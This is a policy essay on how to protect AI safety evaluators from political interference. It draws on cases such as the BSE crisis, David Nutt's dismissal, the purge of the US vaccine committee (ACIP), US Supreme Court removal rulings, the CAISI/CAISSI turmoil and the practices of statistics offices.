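An evaluator with the power to decide attracts the most pressure, because its approval could be worth billions to a developer. It also acquires a stake in its own past decisions. If Wexcombe approved Orrin's model in March and finds a flaw in June, publishing the flaw means admitting a mistake. But nobody can ignore its findings. Medicines regulators have this power and many people trust them, but they can make a manufacturer prove its case through long-established kinds of trial. AI evaluators have no comparable standard of proof, so a decision would rest more on their own judgement, and a disappointed developer could more easily portray it as arbitrary.

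### Risk assessment and risk management

Food regulators distinguish "risk assessment", estimating how likely and how serious a harm is, from "risk management", choosing what to do about it. A committee of the US National Research Council drew the distinction in 1983 but advised against giving the two jobs to separate organisations. The European Union did separate them after Britain's BSE (mad cow disease) crisis.

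Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and the safety of its products. In 1989 a scientific committee advised that BSE was most unlikely to affect people, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. For years officials cited the reassurance and seldom mentioned the warning. In March 1996 the government admitted that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal brain disease in people. Britain then moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which can publish its advice to ministers. The EU created the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses risks while the EU's political institutions decide what to allow. A ministry that promotes the AI industry and also runs an AI evaluator has the same conflict of interest as the agriculture ministry had.

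Critics of the separation reply that assessors can't avoid value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. Anyone who calls a model "safe" makes this kind of decision.

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about what counts as safe. In the earlier example, the honest evaluator's clean report leaves a 2.4% risk that the model is unsafe. Someone who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 10 times as bad as holding back a safe one should hold the model back only if the risk exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, and so should release it. Someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad should hold the model back whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%, and so should refuse to release it even after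 the clean report.

The critics are right, but politicians can set the threshold in advance and leave the measuring to the evaluator. Wexcombe can then report the rate of break-ins, how uncertain it is, and whether it exceeds the threshold. Seven successes in twenty trials is a rate of 35%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. That is clearly above a threshold of 10%, but the true rate could be on either side of a threshold of 25%. Politicians should also decide beforehand whether to treat a model in that position as exceeding the threshold. They can't foresee every judgement, so Wexcombe will still have to make some, such as how long to let the model keep trying, and it should state them openly.

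### The dismissal of David Nutt

Advisers can lose their posts even when they have no power to make decisions. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises the British government on how strictly to classify illegal drugs. The government had moved cannabis into a stricter class against the council's advice, and had refused to move ecstasy into a less strict one. In July 2009 Nutt gave a lecture on drug harms at King's College London, and the charity that had invited him published an edited version in late October, according to Garside's *Open letter to the Home Secretary*. The next day the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him.

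According to Times Higher Education's *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*, Nutt had said that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness, and that those who wanted to reclassify ecstasy had "won the intellectual argument". Johnson wrote that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy", and Nutt replied that the two clearly overlap.

Findings and policy overlap in his own remarks. The size of the cannabis risk is a scientific question, although calling it "relatively small" is already partly a judgement. The claim about ecstasy is closer to policy. A mandate confined to findings would have protected the remark about cannabis much better than the one about ecstasy. But ministers had also blurred the line between findings and policy. In The Independent's *Sacked*, the neuroscientist Colin Blakemore complained that advice had been rejected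 before it was published.

Corbyn (2009) reported in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* that two members of the council resigned in protest within days, leaving 28. Three more resigned after a meeting with Johnson. In Times Higher Education's *Reefer madness*, a chair of the Food Standards Agency claimed to have deserved the sack a dozen times by the same standard.

The affair led to the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010). They allow independent advisers to publish their research, talk to the press and make their advice public even when it contradicts policy. The advisory body sets the publication date after discussing it with the government, which should not criticise or reject the advice before then. A minister inclined to reject the advice should normally meet the body's chair first. The government should explain its decision publicly and represent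 the evidence accurately.

These rules address much of what went wrong in 2009, but they have weak points, including a rule that tells both sides not to "undermine mutual trust". *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* (Corbyn, 2010) reports that the government dropped a line about working together to reach a "shared position" but kept the trust clause despite protests from eminent academics. A minister can call almost any embarrassing statement a breach of trust, and Johnson had justified dismissing Nutt by saying he had lost confidence in him. Nutt told the Science Media Centre that trust was a two-way process that ministers could not impose by decree.

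Complaints under the Principles go to chief scientific advisers inside the government, and there is no penalty for a breach. The Principles also exclude civil servants, so they apparently would not protect staff of the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department.

### The American vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Johnson could ignore the drugs council, but ACIP's recommendations have legal consequences, because several federal laws refer to them in setting which vaccines insurers must cover and which ones children get free. The medical groups that later sued the government still called ACIP "a primarily advisory body", according to *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), because the CDC's director has to adopt a recommendation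 before it affects coverage. Even so, a health secretary who wants a different vaccine schedule has good reason to change the committee's members.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the US vaccine advisory committee, ACIP. He claimed that they had acted "as a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to BioSpace's *Postponed ACIP Meeting Rescheduled for Mid-March*. He named the first replacements two days later. Appointments had usually taken about two years and involved applications, references and a review by a steering committee, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

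The new committee voted to stop routinely recommending COVID-19 vaccines and to let parents and doctors decide whether to vaccinate most newborns against hepatitis B. It also voted to remove the preservative thimerosal from flu vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC cut the childhood schedule much further without a recommendation from the committee.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended the January schedule, the new committee's votes and 13 of its 15 appointments. The law requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced, and he found that only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful vaccine experience. He also held that the CDC could not bypass the committee, because Congress had named it in statutes. His ruling is preliminary, and the government appealed only the part about appointments.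 In April the government renewed the committee's charter with changed wording. In *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026), the Georgetown Center for Children and Families read the new wording as a guide to Kennedy's priorities.

The ruling restored the old advice, but ACIP could not issue any new advice because it no longer had enough members to vote. Raymond (2026), reporting on the appeal hearing in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, wrote that ACIP had cancelled two meetings by early October and would probably cancel a third. The government's lawyer argued at the hearing that the court might block any new appointees as well, and the chief judge complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the existing ones. Advice on measles vaccines stays useful for years, but an AI evaluator frozen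 by a court for nearly seven months would have nothing to report on the models people were using by then.

### The EPA's rule on grant-holders

Kennedy justified the dismissals as a way to free the committee from industry. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had earlier used a seemingly neutral rule to change its own panels in the name of independence. In October 2017 its head, Scott Pruitt, barred anyone who held an EPA grant from its advisory committees, with an exception for state, tribal and local governments. He argued that scientists who take the agency's money might hesitate to criticise it, and said committee members had received about $77 million in grants over three years.

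The worry is reasonable, but EPA grants go largely to university scientists, and the rule did not bar employees of companies the EPA regulates. On the agency's main Science Advisory Board, the share of academics fell and the share of industry scientists rose. Researchers described boards of different composition to Americans, who thought a board with an industry majority was more likely to promote business interests than one with an academic majority.

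Scientists and environmental groups challenged the rule in several courts. In early 2020 a federal court in New York and then the appeals court in Washington ruled against it, because the EPA had not adequately explained why it abandoned its earlier position that its grants did not compromise advisers. The rule had shaped appointments for more than two years when the EPA dropped it that summer. The judges left open whether a government may ever exclude grant-holders, so a better-argued version might survive. In 2021 the next administration dismissed all the members of two of the EPA's main science panels, saying it wanted to undo political influence.

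Anyone drafting a conflict-of-interest rule for an AI evaluator should therefore list the people it would exclude and see who is left. A rule against taking money from campaigners or governments, with no matching rule for developers, could leave mostly people from the developers eligible.

### Whether visible interference lowers trust

Kennedy predicted that the new vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), 50% of 2,205 American adults trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% of 3,343 adults a year earlier. Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents, but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. About two-thirds of the public thought leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much.

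The research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,426 adults in January. Among those who had heard about the new schedule, 53% said it lowered their trust in federal health agencies and 14% said it raised it. Only 34% of all the adults were confident that these agencies act without outside interference.

These polls can't separate anger about the committee from dislike of its advice or of the administration. Trust in local health departments, whose advisers Kennedy did not replace, also fell, by 12 percentage points in the Harvard poll. If the CDC would have lost 12 points anyway, events at the federal level account for the other 15.

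Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) ran a better-controlled test with 5,566 people. The EPA had defended spraying citrus trees with antibiotics under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, on the same scientific evidence, so the researchers could truthfully link the policy to either president. People supported spraying less when the researchers linked it to the party they opposed. Nothing in the experiment suggested that either president had distorted the science, so an evaluator may lose trust merely by appearing to belong to the government. A minister could therefore damage trust in Wexcombe by announcing its results herself, even if she reports them accurately.

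People should trust a committee less if its members know less, but it also matters whether they have another source to rely on. In an Axios/Ipsos poll reported in CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*, 35% of Americans had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics than in the federal guidelines, and only 8% trusted the CDC more. People who stop believing Wexcombe may not have another source.

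### A model mandate and a hard case

The following clause keeps findings with the evaluator and decisions with the minister:

> The evaluator tests AI models for the dangers that parliament has listed and any others it considers serious, using methods it chooses. Before testing begins, the minister publishes the level of each danger above which a developer needs permission to release a model, and states who gets the benefit of any doubt. The minister may not change the level for a model already under test. The evaluator reports what it found, how certain it is, what it could not examine, and whether the model exceeds the level, but does not recommend for or against release. It publishes its report seven days after sending it to the minister and the developer. It may leave out only details that would help someone cause harm, and must say if it has done so. No developer may release a model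 above the level until the evaluator has published its report and the minister has given permission, with published reasons that describe the findings accurately. The evaluator may explain its findings in public and correct anyone who misdescribes them.

The requirement to give reasons and describe the evidence accurately comes from the UK Principles, under which the government only "should" do so. The clause leaves out mutual trust. A finding above the level has a legal effect, so the evaluator would be worth capturing, as ACIP was. But that effect is only to make the minister decide in public.

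Suppose the minister has set the level for break-ins at 10%. Orrin is ten days from releasing its model when Wexcombe sends the minister a result of seven in twenty, or 35%. She wants the model released, because a foreign rival is about to launch a similar product and Orrin's model is very good at reading medical scans.

She asks Wexcombe to mention that its test network lacked the monitoring that most hospitals have. If this is true, Wexcombe should add it, as it would if a critic had pointed it out. She then asks it to call the danger "manageable". Wexcombe should refuse, because whether the danger is manageable depends on what hospitals can afford and what risks they are willing to accept. Next, she asks for a new test with Orrin's latest safeguards switched on. Wexcombe can reasonably agree, but it should still publish the existing result on the seventh day. She could raise the level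 to 40%, but only for later models.

On the eighth day the minister permits the release, as she is entitled to do, and publishes her reasons. If she also announces that Wexcombe found the model safe, Wexcombe's director should publicly correct her. If a journalist then asks whether the minister has made a mistake, the director should decline to answer and describe what the tests found, such as which defences the model failed to get past. If the director criticised the decision, the minister's supporters could dismiss the seven break-ins as part of a campaign against it.

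This restraint is hardest to defend when the danger is catastrophic, such as when the model could help a novice make a pathogen. But if the director spoke against release only in the worst cases, people would take her silence in every other case as approval. Parliament could instead set a second, higher level above which no minister may permit release. A director who still thinks a minister's decision to permit release is reckless can resign and say so as a private citizen. Either way, the hospital manager can read the finding and the minister's reasons before the model goes on sale, and keep it off her network if they don't persuade her.

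## Choosing the legal form and protecting the head from dismissal

Under the model mandate, Wexcombe's director publishes her report on Orrin's model seven days after sending it to the minister. Her right to publish does little good if the minister can replace her before then. That depends largely on Wexcombe's legal form, which also determines who controls its budget and who can close it.

### Five legal forms

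| Legal form | Who appoints the head | Who can dismiss the head | Who sets the budget | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of a ministry, such as the UK AI Security Institute | The minister or senior officials | The same people, within employment law | The ministry | A ministerial decision |
| Statutory agency with one head | The government, sometimes with the legislature's consent | Usually the government, on the terms in the statute | The legislature, usually on the government's proposal | A new law, or no money |
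| Multi-member commission, such as the US Federal Trade Commission | The president, seat by seat, with the Senate's consent | The president | Congress | A new law, or no money |
| Body answering to the legislature, such as the US Government Accountability Office | The legislature, or the president with its advice | Mainly the legislature | The legislature | A new law, or no money |
| Private nonprofit, such as METR | Its board | Its board | Its board, from what funders give | The board's decision, or the loss of its funders |

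A ministry can set up a unit within months, without waiting for legislation, and the unit can use the ministry's staff and security clearances. But in law the unit is part of the ministry. A minister who dislikes its work can redirect it or merge it with something else without a vote.

Only a new law can change the duties of a statutory agency. Statutes differ in how well they protect the agency's head from dismissal. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, has one of the better arrangements. The finance minister chooses its chair, but a House of Commons committee must approve both the appointment and any dismissal.

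In a commission, several people share the top job, so a government has to replace most of them to control the body. Members can also dissent in public, which alerts outsiders to a dispute. But commissions have to meet and vote, which takes time, and Orrin is ten days from releasing its model. Wexcombe could have a commission appoint the director and approve the testing methods, and leave individual reports to the director.

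Ministers have the least control over a body that answers to the legislature. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, and the president alone cannot dismiss its head, the Comptroller General. But legislators have interests too. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by nearly half, although Congress eventually kept it about level.

No minister can dismiss the head of a private nonprofit. But a nonprofit has no legal power to demand a model for testing, so Wexcombe would depend on Orrin's cooperation. A legally private organization can also be less independent of government than it appears. The body that oversees auditors of American companies is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but a federal agency appoints its board, and in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government. Anyone judging a private evaluator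 should check who appoints its board.

### Terms of office and dismissal for cause

With a fixed term, the head of an agency can plan to stay in office after the government changes. But a fixed term alone does not prevent dismissal. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the US commissioner of labour statistics partway through her four-year term. For-cause protection limits dismissal to a list of permitted reasons.

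The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, with one term expiring every two years. Unless governors leave early, a president can expect to fill two seats in four years and would need most of a second term to appoint a majority.

A body with a single head can't stagger its leaders' terms, so it needs other safeguards. The Comptroller General, who heads the US Government Accountability Office, serves for 15 years. The president appoints the Comptroller General after a commission of congressional leaders suggests names, and the Senate must approve the choice. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General, and apart from impeachment it can do so only by joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The resolution must cite a ground listed in the law, such as neglect of duty, and the Comptroller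 General has a right to a hearing first.

A Comptroller General cannot be reappointed, and neither can a Federal Reserve governor who has served a full term, so they don't have to win another term. An AI evaluator should copy that rule but make the term shorter. Under a 15-year term like the Comptroller General's, a director appointed in 2026 for her skill at testing that year's models would still be in office in 2041. A single term of about seven years would outlast most governments without keeping her on long after the field had changed.

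Trump tested the governors' protection in August 2025, when he became the first president in the Fed's 111-year history to try to dismiss a governor. He told Lisa Cook that he lacked confidence in her integrity, citing allegations that she had made false statements in mortgage documents before she joined the Fed. Cook sued, and lower courts kept her in office.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four. It held that judges can review the president's decision about what counts as cause, rejecting the government's argument that only he could judge this. It also held that the bar for dismissing a governor is substantial. Whether misconduct meets that bar depends on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. A charge used merely to get the president a "more congenial" governor isn't enough. The Court also held that Cook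 should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so.

Judges can also keep a governor in office while her case continues, which may be the most valuable protection for an AI evaluator. Cook kept her seat during the ten months between her supposed dismissal and the ruling. Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom Trump dismissed in March 2025, was out of office for nearly all of her 15-month case. If Wexcombe's director won her job back after 15 months, Orrin would have replaced the model she had been testing long before then.

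One weakness of for-cause protection is that it gives a government a reason to look for a cause. The justices ruled against Trump because he had skipped the procedure, and they left the mortgage allegations against Lisa Cook to the lower courts. CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reported in August 2026 that the White House had sent Cook a letter saying Trump was considering dismissing her over the same allegations. The letter gave her the warning that the first attempt had lacked.

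The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could write specific causes for removal into the Federal Reserve Act. A statute for an AI safety evaluator should include them from the start. It could limit the causes to incapacity, serious crime and misconduct in the job, state that an unwelcome finding is never a cause, and require someone other than the minister to establish the facts.

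### What American law now allows

For 90 years Congress could protect the members of commissions like the FTC from dismissal over policy. The Supreme Court approved this in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, reasoning that the FTC did not exercise executive power. When Trump dismissed Slaughter and the commission's other remaining Democrat, he told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of any wrongdoing.

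The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), issued on the same day as the Cook ruling, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so he must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises part of it. The FTC does so when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court. Voters also need to know whom to blame when officials use such powers badly.

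That last argument is a good one against an independent evaluator that can block a model, but it is much weaker against one that only tests models. Voters can blame a president for letting a dangerous model onto the market only if someone he could not silence has told them it was dangerous.

Dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which now appear to be on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Fed is the only exception so far, and Justice Sotomayor asked in her dissent why an agency should get special treatment because it influences monetary policy.

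The exception probably does not extend to an AI evaluator. The majority in *Cook* based it on history. It regarded the Fed as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had chartered and which influenced the currency largely free of presidential control. The Congressional Research Service suggests that other agencies might likewise need a counterpart from the founding era. An evaluator's closest counterpart is perhaps the Mint Board of 1792, which checked the metal in the new national mint's coins. The dissenters in *Slaughter* cited it as a partly independent body, but the majority replied that the president could remove its members whenever he liked.

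In a more promising part of the *Slaughter* opinion, the majority accepted that some offices have no executive power at all. It cited an older case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply assist Congress. An evaluator that only tests models and publishes the results could argue that it, too, has no executive power. No court has ruled on such an evaluator, and the argument would probably fail if the evaluator could also fine developers or license private evaluators. An order forcing Orrin to hand over its model would be a harder case.

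The model mandate would need to change for the same reason. An American court might regard a finding that obliges Orrin to seek permission as an exercise of executive power. Congress could instead give the finding legal effect only once the commerce secretary adopts it, much as the CDC's director adopts the vaccine committee's recommendations. The secretary could refuse, but the finding would already be public.

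The Comptroller General faced the same trade-off between power and protection from dismissal. In 1985 Congress gave him a part in ordering automatic spending cuts. He kept his protection but lost this new power the next year, when the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The safest arrangement for an American evaluator is therefore probably to test and report for Congress and leave decisions to the president's officials.

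Even then, Congress should choose the head itself. The US Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, but the president appoints the librarian, who appoints its head. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the librarian. He then dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, a day after it released a draft report concluding that AI companies could not always use copyrighted works for training without permission. The timing doesn't prove that he dismissed her because of the report. The Supreme Court has let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues, without deciding who is right.

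If Congress puts an evaluator in the executive branch, someone below the president could appoint its head. Past rulings allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of some junior officials with narrow duties. *Slaughter* did not directly address them, but *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the decision effectively overruled more cases than the one it named.

Congress can also set voting rules, and the Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a majority large enough to include someone from the opposition party. Such rules could easily backfire on an evaluator. If Wexcombe's commission needed four members present to publish a report, a president could stop publication by dismissing two of its five members and leaving the seats empty. A safer rule would let the director publish unless four members voted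 to withhold the report, because empty seats would then make the report harder to suppress.

Anyone drafting such a law should also consider how it would work without the for-cause clause, because in earlier cases the Supreme Court has struck out that protection and left the agency with all its powers. If a legislature would not want an evaluator to have a particular power under a director whom the president can dismiss at will, it should not grant that power.

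### Closing a body by ending its budget

A legislature can also get rid of a body it finds inconvenient without dismissing anyone. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Its board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, appointed the director for a six-year term and could remove him.

The office sometimes annoyed powerful people. In 1984 it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter judged the prospect of a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles too remote to base policy on. President Reagan had proposed building such a shield, and the paper angered supporters of his plan.

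Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its reports took too long and that other agencies could do the work. Congress cut off its funding, and the office closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so it still exists in law but has no staff or money.

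It is unclear how much the Office of Technology Assessment's findings contributed to Congress's decision to defund it in 1995. Some Republicans resented the office, but the complaint that its reports were slow was fair, and members of Congress were looking for cuts they could make quickly. Having equal numbers from each party on its board made the office hard to capture, but did not make enough legislators feel that they needed it. Posen identified the same problem in central banks without allies. The GAO has since taken over some of the office's work.

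The Fed is safer partly because Congress does not control its budget. An evaluator whose funding requires a new vote each year lacks that protection, even if its director is hard to dismiss.

### The American centre, CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift in emphasis away from safety. By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

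In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Ukrainian journalist Сизов, in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026), identifies him as Collin Burns and cites the Washington Post's unnamed sources, who said that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, a company with which the administration was then in conflict. If they are right, the government removed the head of its evaluator over his connection to one of the companies it evaluates. A director's former employer is a legitimate concern, but the government could have weighed it before hiring him.

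His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, without a public explanation. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November. CAISI's leadership has turned over faster than even that of Argentina's central bank.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

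In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Around the time of the April firing, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

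These changes were easy to make because the centre was set up by administrative decision inside a department. Changing its name, head or reporting line required no vote in Congress and no stated reason. The centre has little of the legal independence suggested by the Associated Press's description of it as "an independent division" of the Commerce Department.

Some defenders of the move to the White House told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre could use the money, since it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget and less than half of what the Office of Technology Assessment cost in 1995, even before inflation. It could also use the prominence, since it had been easy to overlook. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw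 its Mythos and Fable models, and in July the White House launched a cybersecurity programme without naming the centre among the agencies taking part, according to Сизов. A White House official gave The Information a more practical reason for the move, poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Prominence would help the centre's findings reach decision-makers, but it wouldn't give the hospital manager any reason to believe them. Congress could raise the centre's budget without moving its staff. A president who has praised an AI company's new model would also have staff nearby who knew how the model had performed in tests.

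Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that officials have done so, but the halt in publication has made this harder to check, because outsiders have no recent reports to compare with other evaluators' results. The halt has also made tampering partly unnecessary, because an unpublished report can't change the hospital manager's estimate, however well the centre tested the model.

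### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute's legal position is similar. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal existence of its own. The government created it without an act of Parliament. Its staff are civil servants who act on behalf of the secretary of state. British ministers don't normally hire or dismiss civil servants themselves, which makes a firing like the one in April less likely. But a minister could still change the institute's priorities, merge it with another body or cut its budget.

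Even so, the British institute has gone on publishing test results and has about eight times as much money. Two evaluators with almost the same legal form have therefore fared very differently, so the form can't explain CAISSI's troubles, though it does explain how quickly a government could act once it had decided to. The British institute's independence in practice depends on ministers' restraint, and a new minister might show less.

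In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised legislation to make the institute an arm's-length body, meaning a public body that ministers do not run from day to day. The government had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025. The change would not necessarily end the institute's close contact with the intelligence agencies or its access to ministers, which are the benefits of leaving it as it is. An arm's-length body can also have security clearances, and ministers who find its work useful would presumably keep reading it.

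Parliament could give the institute protections that Congress may no longer be able to give an executive agency, because British courts don't strike down acts of Parliament. A statute could make the institute a separate legal body, give its director a single seven-year term, and require a Commons committee to approve her appointment and any dismissal, as with the Office for Budget Responsibility. A government with a majority could repeal the statute, but it would have to ask Parliament openly. Under the same statute, a minister who wanted to dismiss Wexcombe's director on the sixth day would first have to persuade the committee, and the report would probably be out before the committee met.

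## Protecting methods and publication: what statistics offices show

A minister who can't dismiss Wexcombe's director can still try to change how Wexcombe counts a break-in, or ask it to delay its report until after an election. Statistics offices have long faced such pressure, because a bad unemployment or inflation figure can lose a government votes. An AI evaluator could borrow many of the rules they use to resist it.

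### The rules for official figures

Under the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, statistical agencies should choose their methods based on "strictly professional considerations". A minister can ask for figures on young people without jobs, but statisticians decide whether someone who worked for one hour last week counts as employed. According to Statistics Poland's *The European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), the European code also lets statisticians choose their data sources and decide when to release statistics. The code gives the head of each office "sole responsibility" for compiling and publishing its statistics, as the economist Miranda Xafa notes in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT’s Andreas Georgiou continues*.

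Statistics offices also announce release dates well in advance. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps a public calendar of these dates on the same website as its monthly jobs report, the *Employment Situation News Release* (2026). A president who wanted to delay a bad report by a week would have to ask for a change that everyone could see.

First estimates are often wrong because some employers answer the survey late. Statistics offices publish these estimates and revise them on a known schedule as more answers arrive. They list mistakes separately from these revisions.

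Statisticians also keep their figures apart from political comment. *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, guidance from the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), advises that releases be non-partisan and avoid prescribing policy. Ministers can comment in a separate statement under their own names.

Governments have been less willing to give up early access to the figures. Britain's *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* required an independent board, now called the UK Statistics Authority, to write a code of practice, but barred the code from dealing with early access. Ministers set those rules themselves, as the UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-release access* explains. They kept this power after a parliamentary committee asked the government to hand it to the Authority, a request reported in Civil Service World's *PASC calls for legislation to control pre-release access to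 statistics*. The committee also wanted as few people as possible to see the figures early, and only a few hours before release.

### Early access in Britain

The government argued that ministers needed early access so they could be briefed before commenting on the figures. The list of recipients kept growing, from about ten people for the national output figures in 2006 to about 50 by 2015. More than 100 people saw some other figures a day before publication.

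Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, looked for signs that some of these people, or their friends, were trading on what they knew. Traders have already acted on what they expect, so only a surprise should move prices. The researchers measured each surprise by subtracting the median forecast from the published figure, then tracked the pound against the dollar from 90 minutes before each release until five minutes after it.

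The pound started moving in the right direction about half an hour before retail sales, consumer price and industrial production figures were published. On average, 42% of the total movement came before the release. The Office for National Statistics ended nearly all early access to its figures on 1 July 2017. The early movement then shrank by about 94%, and the reaction at the moment of release grew by about 32%. Two private business surveys, which officials had never received early, had shown no early movement.

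Leaks are the most likely explanation, although nobody identified a leaker. Some traders may forecast well, but skilled forecasters had no reason to stop in July 2017. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because officials also received output figures early and there was no significant early movement before their release. The study is evidence only about leaks and does not suggest that anyone altered a figure.

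The statisticians stopped sharing the figures early without Parliament forcing them to. The law still left the rules on early access to ministers, so the statisticians were more independent in practice than in law. They kept an exception for people who need a figure early to make a decision in the public interest, such as some Bank of England staff just before an interest-rate decision.

### How an outsider exposed Argentina's inflation figures

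Inflation became a political problem in Argentina in 2006, when the annual rate rose above 12%. According to Cavallo's slides *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021), the government tried to find out which shops the national statistics office sampled. Anyone who knows the list can press only those shops to hold down their prices. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the office and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 10% that year, while surveys found that people expected 30%.

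In *Online and official price indexes*, Alberto Cavallo (2013) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked Argentina's official price figures. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the price of every product on the website of the country's largest supermarket. He averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, and gave each category the weight it has in the official index.

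The online index rose by 20.1% a year on average, against 8.4% in the comparable official figures. He also collected prices from a supermarket in each of four other countries, where the two sources roughly agreed. In Chile, for example, online inflation was 3.0% and official inflation was 3.2%, and in Venezuela they were 27.4% and 29.4%.

Because a single supermarket might be unusual, Cavallo repeated the comparison with a second one that had richer customers. He then tried only goods under government price controls, and finally the 45 foods in the official basket for measuring extreme poverty. The gap between online and official inflation remained every time. An index built from one third of the online inflation rate closely matched the official one. He therefore suspected that somebody was changing the totals at the end of the process, where only a handful of people see them, rather than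 altering thousands of individual prices.

Cavallo could do this because shop prices are public and because the statistics office had published its methods before the takeover. The results from other countries made it hard to blame his technique. The government also couldn't stop him, since he collected the prices from abroad. But in February 2011 several economists inside Argentina received large fines and threats of jail for publishing their own estimates, and most stopped. Seven provinces, which depended on the national government for money, announced they would stop publishing theirs.

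The government continued the deception after it was exposed. Cavallo's slides date it from 2007 to 2015. But people who needed a reliable number had one, and the government itself raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, which fits his figures much better than its own.

The UN principles were more than a decade old when Argentina's government took over the country's statistics office. They carry no penalty for violations, so outside measurement did more to protect the public than the principles did.

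### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece's figures on government borrowing had been unreliable for years when Andreas Georgiou became head of its statistics office, ELSTAT, in 2010. That November he sent Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, corrected figures for 2006 to 2009, which raised the 2009 deficit from 13.6% to 15.4% of national output. Eurostat and Greek governments accepted the figures, as Xafa points out in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025).

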